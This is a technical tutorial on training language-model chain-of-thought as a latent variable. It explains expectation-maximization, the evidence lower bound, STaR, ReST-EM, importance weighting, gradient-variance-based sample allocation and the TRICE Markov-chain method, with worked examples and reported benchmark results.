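# Training chain-of-thought as a latent variable: expectation-maximization, variational and GFlowNet objectives

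## Reasoning as a hidden explanation: the probability model

A large language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*. Writing the steps first improves accuracy on many problems in mathematics, logic and common sense, so developers train models to write better chains of thought. One family of methods treats the steps as a *latent variable*, a quantity that is part of a probability model but missing from the data. Here, the data contain the question and the answer but not the reasoning between them. Training adjusts the model so that the reasoning it writes makes the known answer probable.

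The approach responds to a shortage of good written reasoning, which is rare even though questions with correct answers are plentiful. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, pointed out that paying people to write rationales (the text between question and answer) is expensive and that nobody can do it for every interesting problem. Templates can generate rationales automatically, but only where somebody already knows a general solution or a decent rule of thumb. CommonsenseQA, one of the multiple-choice datasets they used, has 9,741 training questions with answers, and they started with written rationales for ten. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, add that a model that imitates human-written reasoning picks up human biases and cannot get much better than its examples.

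Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to adapt a trained model to a task, raises the probability of a target text, so using it to teach reasoning requires written examples of that reasoning. A developer who has only questions and answers can train the model to answer immediately, which loses the benefit of intermediate steps, or look for a way to train on reasoning that nobody wrote down. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman et al., 2023) and *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) take the second approach, treating the missing reasoning as a statistical inference problem.

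### Prior, likelihood, marginal likelihood and posterior

The question is $x$, the rationale is $z$ and the correct answer is $y$. In an example from Hu and colleagues, $x$ is a sentence about a hungry cat, $y$ says that the cat is now sleepy and no longer hungry, and $z$, the missing step between them, is that the cat ate a mouse. The model samples a rationale given the question, then samples an answer given both. Four probabilities describe this process.

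The *prior over rationales* is the probability that the model writes $z$ when it sees only the question. For a rationale of $L$ tokens it is a product of next-token probabilities, which the model computes anyway as it writes:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

The *likelihood*, $p(y \mid x, z)$, is the probability of the correct answer given the question and a particular rationale. There are two common ways to compute it. Hu and colleagues use the probability that the language model assigns to the answer's tokens after the rationale. Phan and colleagues use a checker instead. If the rationale ends with "The answer is (a)", the likelihood is 1 for answer (a) and 0 for every other answer. They argue that a good rationale should leave no doubt about the answer, so a yes-or-no likelihood suits question answering. When a correct answer has many acceptable wordings,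 *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets $y$ stand for the whole set of them.

The *marginal likelihood* is the probability of the correct answer averaged over all the rationales the model might write, each weighted by its prior:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model gives the right answer when it reasons first. It is easy to confuse with the probability that the model answers correctly without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues use separate symbols for the two because a model that answers poorly right away may answer well after reasoning. Latent-variable methods aim to increase the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, averaged over the training questions.

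The *posterior over rationales* is the probability of each rationale once the correct answer is known. Bayes' rule gives it:

$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The posterior reweights the prior toward rationales that make the answer likely. A rationale ranks high if the model was fairly likely to write it and then fairly likely to give the answer.

Here $z$ is ordinary readable text, and it is latent only because the dataset does not include it. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent reasoning" for something different, in which continuous vectors inside the model replace the written steps.

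### Three rationales for one question

Zelikman and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market, and the correct answer is grocery cart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can write only three rationales for this question.

Rationale A is that shoppers carry their items to the till in a cart. It is sound and leads to the right answer with probability 0.9, but the model generates it only a tenth of the time. Rationale B is that fruit goes in a container, which ignores the words about checking out. Both the cart and the fruit basket fit this rationale, and the model picks the cart half the time. Rationale C is that people get grapes at a fruit market. It never leads to the right answer, but the model generates it most often, with a prior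 of 0.7.

| Rationale | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| B, flawed but often lands on the answer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| C, fails | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.19 | 1 |

The marginal likelihood is 0.19, so the model gets this question right about one time in five. Dividing each product by 0.19 gives the posterior. Knowing the answer eliminates C and raises A from 0.1 to 0.47, but B, the flawed rationale, is still slightly more probable than A. This is because B's prior is twice A's, while A's likelihood is only 1.8 times B's. (A would be more probable if B's likelihood were below 0.45.) A rationale's soundness can affect its posterior only through the prior and the likelihood, by making the rationale more natural for the model to write or more reliable in reaching the answer.

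A yes-or-no checker would not change the posterior. If the final answer counts as the last line of the rationale, B splits into two texts with a prior of 0.1 each. The one that ends in the cart scores 1, and the one that ends in the basket scores 0. A with the right answer has a prior of 0.09, so the posterior odds of A to B are still 0.09 to 0.10.

Rationales like B occur in practice. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (124 million parameters) from scratch on iGSM, a synthetic collection of grade-school word problems. Its generator records which quantities each solution must use, so a program can check every step of a model's written working. The training problems needed at most 15 operations and came only with valid, minimal solutions. On problems of that size, correct answers and valid working nearly always went together.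 On the hardest test problems, well beyond the training range, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of those invalid solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, which a quick reader would miss. A correct answer can therefore be weak evidence of a correct derivation even when all the training solutions are valid. The 31.6% figure doesn't estimate how often latent-variable training would produce a rationale like B, because these models had no incentive to reach answers by any route other than valid working.

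### The gradient is an average over the posterior

Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the objective, $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, rises fastest. We assume that the likelihood does not depend on $\theta$, as when a fixed checker supplies it, so training changes only the prior.

The derivation uses one fact twice: the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the thing inside divided by the thing itself. Applied to the marginal likelihood, it gives

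$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \sum_z \frac{p(y \mid x, z)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

Applied in reverse to the prior, it allows the replacement of $\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z \mid x)$ by $p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x).$$

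The fraction is the posterior, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big]\, p_\theta(z \mid x, y).$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning would use if $z$ were a target text in the dataset. The identity therefore implies that raising the log marginal likelihood amounts to fine-tuning on rationales sampled from the posterior, which changes with each model update. Nobody has to write these rationales by hand. STaR does a rough version of this by fine-tuning a model on those of its own rationales that reached the right answer.

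Phan and colleagues build their method on the identity. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result for a likelihood that is either 0 or 1. In that case, the posterior is the prior restricted to successful rationales, so the gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)$ over only those rationales.

If the trained model also supplies the likelihood, the posterior average includes a second term, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, which trains the model to produce the right answer given the rationale.

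### Why nobody can compute the sum

With three rationales, the posterior takes a minute to compute by hand, but a real model can write any text as a rationale. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of exactly 100 tokens, and Zhou and colleagues note that a single reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens. The marginal likelihood sums over all possible rationales, and the posterior has that sum as its denominator.

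Hu and colleagues describe the awkward position this creates. Scoring any one complete text is easy: run the model over question, rationale and answer, and multiply the token probabilities. Writing a rationale from the posterior, token by token, is hard. The first token shows why. Its posterior probability is

$$p(z_1 \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z_1 \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z_1)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

and $p(y \mid x, z_1)$ is the chance of ending at the right answer from that opening, averaged over every possible continuation. So the choice of the first token already requires a sum of the same kind as the original, and every later token requires another.

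Trial and error avoids the sum but can take many attempts. The model writes rationales from the question alone and answers, and we keep the rationales whose answers are right. These are exact samples from the posterior. Phan and colleagues give the expected number of attempts per success as $1/p(y \mid x)$, which is about five for the grapes question and a thousand for a question the model solves once in a thousand tries. A question the model cannot solve never yields a sample. The method therefore produces the fewest samples for difficult questions, from which the model has the most to learn.

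Estimating the marginal likelihood from a handful of draws doesn't help much either. The average likelihood over rationales sampled from the prior is an unbiased estimate of $p(y \mid x)$, but training needs the logarithm, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the lack of an unbiased gradient estimate as the reason for optimizing a lower bound instead.

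### The evidence lower bound

We can waste fewer attempts by drawing rationales from another distribution $q(z)$, the *proposal*, that reaches the answer more often. The proposal is usually a language model that sees both the question and the correct answer and writes a rationale leading to that answer. Its rationales will not follow the posterior exactly, so we need a way to measure the mismatch.

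The standard measure is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), defined for two distributions $q$ and $r$ as

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{r(z)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. In the grapes example, with natural logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior} \,\|\, \text{prior})$ is about 1.25. In the other order it is infinite, because the prior puts weight 0.7 on C and the posterior puts none there. In general, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r)$ penalizes $q$ heavily for producing anything that $r$ rules out, and much less for neglecting something that $r$ allows.

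To connect this with the marginal likelihood, start from Bayes' rule and take logarithms. For any rationale with positive posterior probability,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \big[ p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z) \big] - \log p(z \mid x, y).$$

Subtract $\log q(z)$ from the first term and add it back to the second:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{q(z)} + \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z \mid x, y)}.$$

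Now average both sides over rationales drawn from $q$. The left side does not contain $z$, so it stays as it is. The average of the last term is a KL divergence by definition, which leaves

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\sum_z q(z) \log \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{q(z)}}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x, y)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO ("evidence" is another name for the marginal likelihood). The review *Variational Inference* (2016) explains that the bound holds because a KL divergence is never negative, and notes that the original literature derived it from Jensen's inequality instead. The ELBO equals the log marginal likelihood exactly when the proposal is the posterior. Unlike the marginal likelihood, it is an average over $q$ of quantities that are easy to score, so a moderate number of samples gives a usable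 estimate.

Suppose that a proposal for the grapes question writes the sound rationale A with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.2, and C never. The ELBO is

$$0.8 \log \frac{0.09}{0.8} + 0.2 \log \frac{0.10}{0.2} \approx -1.89.$$

The log marginal likelihood is $\log 0.19 \approx -1.66$, and the gap of about 0.23 is the KL divergence from this proposal to the posterior. A teacher would probably prefer this proposal to the posterior, since it produces the sound rationale four times out of five. But the bound is highest when the proposal equals the posterior, which produces B slightly more often than A.

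Rearranging the ELBO gives the form that Zhou and colleagues use:

$$\text{ELBO} = \sum_z q(z) \log p(y \mid x, z) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The first part rewards proposals whose rationales make the answer likely. The second penalizes proposals that differ from what the model would write without seeing the answer. A proposal that produced unnatural text containing the answer would score well on the first part but poorly on the second.

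A developer can raise the ELBO by changing either the proposal or the language model. With the language model fixed, the left side of the identity does not change, so raising the ELBO moves the proposal toward the posterior. With the proposal fixed, raising it trains the language model to write the proposal's rationales and to answer correctly after them. Tang and colleagues avoid a separate proposal by setting $q$ equal to the prior. The second part of the bound is then zero, which leaves the average of $\log p(y \mid x, z)$ over the model's own rationales. This bound can be loose, and in the grapes example it is minus infinity, because the model writes C most of the time and C has a likelihood of zero. In practice the bound is finite, because a language model's token probabilities are never exactly zero.

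### Outcome reward and policy gradients

Most current training of reasoning models starts from reinforcement learning, where the model makes attempts and a score says how good each one was. An *outcome reward* is a score for a whole attempt that depends on its final result. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of the DeepSeek model, Guo and colleagues gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, and placed no constraint on what the reasoning said. Write $\hat{y}$ for the answer the model gives, which may be wrong, and $R$ for the reward. The objective is the expected reward, and Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive its gradient with the same fact about logarithms as before:

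$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[ R\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z, \hat{y} \mid x) \big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the model's own attempts. This is a *policy gradient* ("policy" being the field's word for the model that acts). The simplest algorithm based on it, REINFORCE, samples some attempts, multiplies each one's gradient by its reward, and averages. A single number covers the entire attempt, so every token of a successful rationale gets the same encouragement, including any tokens that contributed nothing or were mistaken. Many implementations first subtract the average reward of several attempts at the same question, which steadies the estimate and makes below-average attempts less likely.

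When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, $p(y \mid x)$. For the grapes question it is 0.19, the same marginal likelihood as before. Outcome-reward training raises that probability, while the latent-variable methods raise its logarithm.

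## Self-taught reasoning as approximate expectation-maximization

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) trains a model on the rationales it wrote that ended in the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues derived it as an approximate policy gradient. Phan and colleagues later reinterpreted it as a biased version of *expectation-maximization* (EM), a procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. EM specifies which rationales the model should train on, so we can compare them with the ones STaR uses.

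### The STaR loop

STaR starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and a prompt containing a few worked examples.

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question. It uses greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token, so each question gets a single attempt.
2. A program discards every attempt with a wrong answer. Nobody checks the rationales.
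3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the correct answer as a hint (in the grapes question, the word "CORRECT" next to "grocery cart"), and the model tries again. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, it joins the training set without the hint, as if the model had thought of it unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step *rationalization*.
4. Fine-tuning on all the retained rationales starts from the original pretrained model, not from the previous round's model.
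5. The newly trained model generates the rationales for the next round. The loop ends when accuracy stops improving.

Without the third step, a question that the model fails contributes nothing to training, so progress ends when the model stops solving new questions.

### What the experiments found

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, on three kinds of problem.

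In the arithmetic task, GPT-J added two numbers of up to five digits, writing out the sum column by column. It got less than 1% of two-digit sums right from worked examples alone, and 32% after one round of fine-tuning. After 16 rounds, its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, against 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working. Rationalization mainly changed the order of learning. The model improved on several lengths at once, whereas without rationalization it made little progress on each length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

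The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,473 training questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples without rationales | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, worked examples with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
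| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger), fine-tuned to answer directly | 73.0 | not reported |

Removing rationalization lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 3.7 points. The drop was 9 points, from 69.9% to 60.9%, when the fine-tuning examples did not include the worked examples from the prompt. In the best run, the model solved 78.2% of the training questions without a hint, and hinted rationales covered only another 8.5%.

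The GSM8K comparison is much weaker evidence for rationalization. Hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions. The run with rationalization also lasted ten rounds longer, which could easily explain the 0.6-point difference.

The loop also needs a model that can already reason a little. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. When questions are easy to guess, the filter lets many bad rationales through. A worthless rationale reaches the right answer about 20% of the time on a five-way multiple-choice question and about half the time on a yes-or-no question.

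### Expectation-maximization, exactly

EM alternates between two steps. Let $\theta_t$ be the model's parameters after round $t$. The *E-step* (for expectation) computes the posterior over rationales under the current model, for every training question:

$$q_{t+1}(z) = p_{\theta_t}(z \mid x, y).$$

The *M-step* (for maximization) holds these posteriors fixed and refits the model to them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_z q_{t+1}(z) \log p_\theta(z, y \mid x),$$

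where $p_\theta(z, y \mid x)$ is the prior times the likelihood. The M-step is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with rationales from the posterior as the target texts.

Both steps raise the ELBO, the first by changing the proposal and the second by changing the model. Summed over the training questions,

$$\log p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \text{ELBO}(q_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \;\ge\; \text{ELBO}(q_{t+1}, \theta_t) \;=\; \log p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x).$$

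The first and last relations follow from the ELBO properties given earlier, and the middle one holds because the M-step maximizes the ELBO over $\theta$. So a round of exact EM never makes the correct answers less probable overall. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a similar guarantee for expected reward, including rewards from a learned model instead of an answer checker.

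Suppose the grapes question is the only training question and the model can adopt any probabilities. If training changes only the prior, one M-step sets the prior to the old posterior: 0.47 for the sound rationale A, 0.53 for the flawed rationale B and zero for C. The marginal likelihood rises from 0.19 to 0.69. Each further round multiplies the odds of A to B by 1.8, the ratio of their likelihoods, so A's probability approaches 1.

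STaR, however, also trains the model to write the answer after the rationale, so the M-step makes "grocery cart" certain after both A and B. The marginal likelihood reaches 1 in a single round, the likelihoods no longer favor A, and B's probability stays at 0.53 in all later rounds. In practice a model trains on thousands of questions at once, and reasoning like B's, which ignores half the question, will lead to wrong answers on some of them. The objective discourages B only through those wrong answers.

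### How STaR departs from EM

The first three steps of the loop take the place of the E-step, and the fine-tuning is the M-step. Restarting from the pretrained model is consistent with EM in principle, since the M-step is defined by the best parameters, regardless of where the search for them starts. The loop departs from EM by decoding greedily, relying on a single stored rationale per question, and treating hinted rationales as if they came from the posterior.

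The trial-and-error sampling from the previous section, called *rejection sampling*, would give an exact E-step. Greedy decoding replaces the random samples with one fixed text. If we treat each rationale in the grapes example as a single choice, greedy decoding always picks C, the most probable one, and fails, whereas random sampling would succeed on 19% of attempts. On easier questions greedy decoding succeeds, but it returns the same rationale every time, even if the posterior contains others.

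Zelikman and colleagues used greedy decoding (temperature 0) because at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, more attempts reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On arithmetic, the written working degenerated into nonsense. This may have been a limitation of GPT-J. Phan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 from a stronger model, PaLM 2-M, and also saw right answers with wrong reasoning, but the model kept improving on most tasks.

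STaR stores a batch of rationales and takes many gradient steps on it, so the rationales become outdated as the model changes. EM allows this, because its M-step also holds the posterior fixed, but one rationale per question is a poor approximation of the full posterior. Phan and colleagues found that the model effectively memorized its training rationales, and that greedy decoding then reproduced them at the start of the next round. Their own algorithm, TRICE, draws a new rationale each time a question comes up.

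### The missing correction for hinted rationales

The hinted model is a proposal distribution, $q(z \mid x, y)$, so its rationales need not follow the posterior. Zelikman and colleagues described rationalization as sampling from such a distribution and left the connection to future work.

Suppose that with the hint the model writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. This is plausible, since "fruit goes in a container, so the answer is the grocery cart" is easy to write when the answer is already known. All of these rationales end in the cart, so the filter keeps them all, and fine-tuning teaches the model to write A and B with these same probabilities.

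*Importance weighting* is the standard correction. Each sampled rationale gets the weight

$$w(z) = \frac{p(z, y \mid x)}{q(z \mid x, y)},$$

which is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the probability that the proposal writes $z$. For A the weight is $0.09 / 0.2 = 0.45$, and for B it is $0.10 / 0.8 = 0.125$. Out of 100 hinted rationales, about 20 are A's, with a total weight of 9, and about 80 are B's, with a total weight of 10. Dividing by 19 gives 0.47 and 0.53, the posterior. The average weight is 0.19, which is the marginal likelihood.

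If training changes only the prior, as before, copying the hinted proportions without the correction gives a marginal likelihood of $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$ after one round, compared with 0.69 for the weighted version.

Computing the weights takes little extra work, because the model can score a finished rationale with and without the hint. But most weights shrink toward zero as rationales get longer, because each weight is the product of one ratio per token, and most of these ratios are a little below 1. If the ratio were typically 0.97, a rationale of 100 tokens would have a weight of about 0.05 and one of 300 tokens about 0.0001. Rare samples with very large weights balance this out on average, but a small batch will usually contain none of them. Phan and colleagues tried reweighted wake-sleep, which uses these weights and also trains the proposal. Short rationales got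 the highest weights, so the model wrote shorter and shorter ones, and in some runs it ended up writing none.

There is good evidence that the mismatch matters in practice. Zelikman and colleagues give an example in which a man is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model, which had seen hints during training, argued that an airport is a place to wait for flights but then concluded with the hinted answer, the train station. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that rationalization produced substantially more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, report much the same from their early tests.

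*Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. It uses LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model that can fill in blanks in any order. With the answer fixed at the end of the text, the model can fill in the reasoning before it, with no hint in the prompt. On 1,000 GSM8K training questions that the instruction-tuned version had failed, 44.1% of the filled-in rationales were correct, compared with 37.0% with a STaR-style hint. For the base version, the figures were 33.9% and 13.5%. The large gap for the base model shows that the way the model receives the answer matters a lot, though correctness doesn't directly measure how close the rationales are to the posterior.

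Some recent methods make part of the correction. *Recon* (2026), which trains models to predict what a person will do, generates rationales from the known action and then checks whether a model can recover the action from the rationale with the action itself withheld. It selects the rationale that does best. A check of this kind brings back the likelihood but not the prior. Weighting the hinted grapes rationales by likelihood alone would give 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B, about halfway from the hinted proportions to the posterior. (Selecting the single best rationale, as *Recon* does, would pick A whenever it turned up.)

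*In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) does the reverse, sampling rationales from the question alone and weighting each token by its probability under the hinted model divided by its probability under the prior. This corrects for sampling from the prior, but the target is the hinted model, which the method uses as an estimate of the posterior. In the grapes example, the target would still be 0.2 and 0.8.

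### ReST-EM: more samples and no hints

A simpler response is to drop the hints and sample more, as Singh and colleagues did in 2023 with ReST-EM. In the E-step, the model generates many solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.7, and an automatic check keeps the correct ones. The M-step fine-tunes the pretrained model on them. This is EM by rejection sampling, except that the sampling uses a lowered temperature and excludes some unlikely tokens.

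"Beyond Human Data" tested ReST^EM on PaLM 2 models using MATH, which has 7,500 competition problems for training, and the introductory part of APPS, which has 2,342 programming problems with test cases. The model wrote 32 solutions per problem for MATH and 64 for APPS. Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and 6.34 points for the larger PaLM 2-L.

Singh and colleagues also found that the model's own solutions were better training data than human ones. They took about 5,000 MATH questions and fine-tuned one model on a single human-written solution to each, and another on a single model-written solution to each. They suggest that the model's own solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would naturally produce.

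On MATH, updating the posterior over several rounds worked slightly better than drawing one large batch of samples. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, while the ordinary procedure reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made test performance worse even as training performance kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small set of problems. Restarting from the pretrained model each round seems to limit overfitting. A variant that instead continued from the previous round's model did about as well on APPS but clearly worse on HumanEval, a programming test it had not trained on.

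Sampling the same number of solutions for every problem overweights easy problems. With 32 attempts, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, and one it solves 5% of the time yields one or two. EM weights every problem equally, but fine-tuning on the pooled correct solutions would give the easy problem about 18 times the weight of the hard one. Singh and colleagues limited the imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem. Zhou and colleagues have since shown that the objective of rejection-sampling fine-tuning implicitly weights problems by the model's accuracy on them.

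### Allocating samples to reduce gradient variance

With a cap, the model still uses computation to write surplus solutions to easy problems, which are then discarded. Yao and colleagues instead decide in advance how many attempts to give each problem.

Let $p_i$ be the model's success rate on question $i$ and $n_i$ the number of attempts. The expected number of accepted rationales is $n_i p_i$, and the fewer there are, the noisier the estimate of that question's gradient. Yao and colleagues show that the variance of the whole gradient estimate is at most

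$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\, n_i},$$

where $G_i^2$ is the average squared length of the gradient over accepted rationales. For a fixed total number of attempts, the bound is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i / \sqrt{p_i}$. Hard questions get more attempts, and so do questions whose rationales would change the model a lot.

Suppose two questions have equal gradients, success rates of 64% and 4%, and a shared budget of 40 attempts. An even split gives each question 20 attempts, which produce about 13 successes on the easy question and fewer than one on the hard one. The formula gives the easy question 8 attempts and the hard one 32, which produce about 5 and 1.3 successes. The bound on the variance is about a quarter lower than with the even split.

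On its own, the formula would allocate many attempts to questions that the model can't solve or whose recorded answers are wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty that reduces the allocation toward zero as the success rate approaches zero. With their settings and equal gradients, questions the model solves about 3% of the time get the largest share.

Neither $p_i$ nor $G_i$ is known beforehand, so every round begins with a few trial attempts at each question to estimate them. Yao and colleagues call this allocation scheme GVM and added it to both RAFT++ and GRPO. RAFT++ is a form of iterative rejection-sampling fine-tuning. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks.

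| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.94 | 23.39 |
| RAFT++ | 36.42 | 49.06 |
| RAFT++ with GVM | 39.64 | 49.13 |
| GRPO | 38.11 | 49.07 |
| GRPO with GVM | 40.42 | 49.86 |

The smaller model gained two to three points and the larger one hardly anything. The main benefit was speed. In the RAFT++ experiments on the smaller model, training converged about twice as fast with 8 samples per question and about four times as fast with 32. Those figures count only update steps, so the saving in total computation must be smaller once the trial attempts are included. All of the experiments used Qwen models on mathematics.

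On the 7B model, RAFT++, which discards wrong answers and fine-tunes on the rest, did about as well as GRPO, a full reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Successors and current use

In 2026, work on allocation moved largely to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. The allocation problem is worse in GRPO than in rejection-sampling EM, which wastes only failed attempts. In GRPO, a question contributes no gradient if its attempts all succeed or all fail, because none of them is better than average.

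*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) keeps the goal of minimizing gradient variance but replaces the trial attempts with a prediction based on earlier results for the same question and similar ones. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) starts with a few attempts at a question and abandons it if they suggest that the whole group will have the same result, which frees the remaining attempts for new questions. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives fewer attempts to questions that repeatedly produce uniform results, and lets the total budget vary during training.

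Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is now used mostly as one stage in a longer training process. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes it as a common way to build data for supervised fine-tuning. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) uses it before reinforcement learning. A teacher model writes several rationales for each recommendation, and training keeps the one that most increases the probability of the correct item, provided it beats a prediction made without any rationale. *GenoMorph* (2026), a system for reasoning about genes and disease, uses it after reinforcement learning to remove wrong, malformed and needlessly long outputs. These last two methods select rationales by criteria other than posterior probability, so they are further from EM than ReST-EM was.

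Researchers still argue about how to choose the sampling distribution. Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025) consider it the main challenge in applying EM to reasoning, and compare rejection sampling under a fixed budget, STaR, and a version of STaR that uses hints for every question. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, and reports that it often improves accuracy but makes calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, much worse.

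## Sampling rationales from the posterior with a Markov chain

Rejection sampling draws rationales from the exact posterior, but it produces nothing for a question when every attempt fails. In 2023, Phan and colleagues published TRICE (Tuning Rationales with Independence-Chain Expectation-maximization), which handles such cases by keeping the last rationale that worked.

### One stored rationale per question

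TRICE keeps one rationale in memory for each training question. A model that sees the answer usually writes the initial ones. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a batch of questions and looks up their stored rationales.
2. The current model writes one new rationale for each question without seeing the answer.
3. A new rationale that ends in the correct answer replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
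4. A gradient step makes the rationales now in memory more probable. It skips any question whose stored rationale is still wrong.

Hints affect only the chain's starting point, because the model generates every later rationale without one. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues dropped hints because hints slowed convergence and worsened results.

### Why it is right to accept every correct rationale

A *Markov chain* is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) samples from a distribution that is hard to sample from directly by running a Markov chain that converges to it. In TRICE, the state is the stored rationale for a question, and the target distribution is the posterior.

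The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is a general way to build such a chain. Given the current state $z$, it draws a candidate $\tilde z$ from a proposal $r$ and accepts it with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\tilde z, y \mid x)\,/\,r(\tilde z)}{p(z, y \mid x)\,/\,r(z)}\right\}.$$

The numerator and denominator are importance weights of the kind that would correct hinted rationales, so the rule compares the candidate's weight with that of the current state. (This form holds when the proposal ignores the current state, which makes the chain an "independence chain".) TRICE uses the prior as its proposal. The prior then cancels, which leaves the ratio of likelihoods:

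$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y \mid x, \tilde z)}{p(y \mid x, z)}\right\}.$$

With a yes-or-no checker, each likelihood is 1 or 0, so the chain accepts a candidate whenever it is correct. If the stored rationale is correct, the chain accepts a correct candidate because the ratio is 1/1 and rejects an incorrect one because the ratio is 0/1. If the stored rationale is wrong, the chain accepts any correct candidate, but if the candidate is also wrong, the ratio is undefined (0/0) and the chain keeps the stored rationale.

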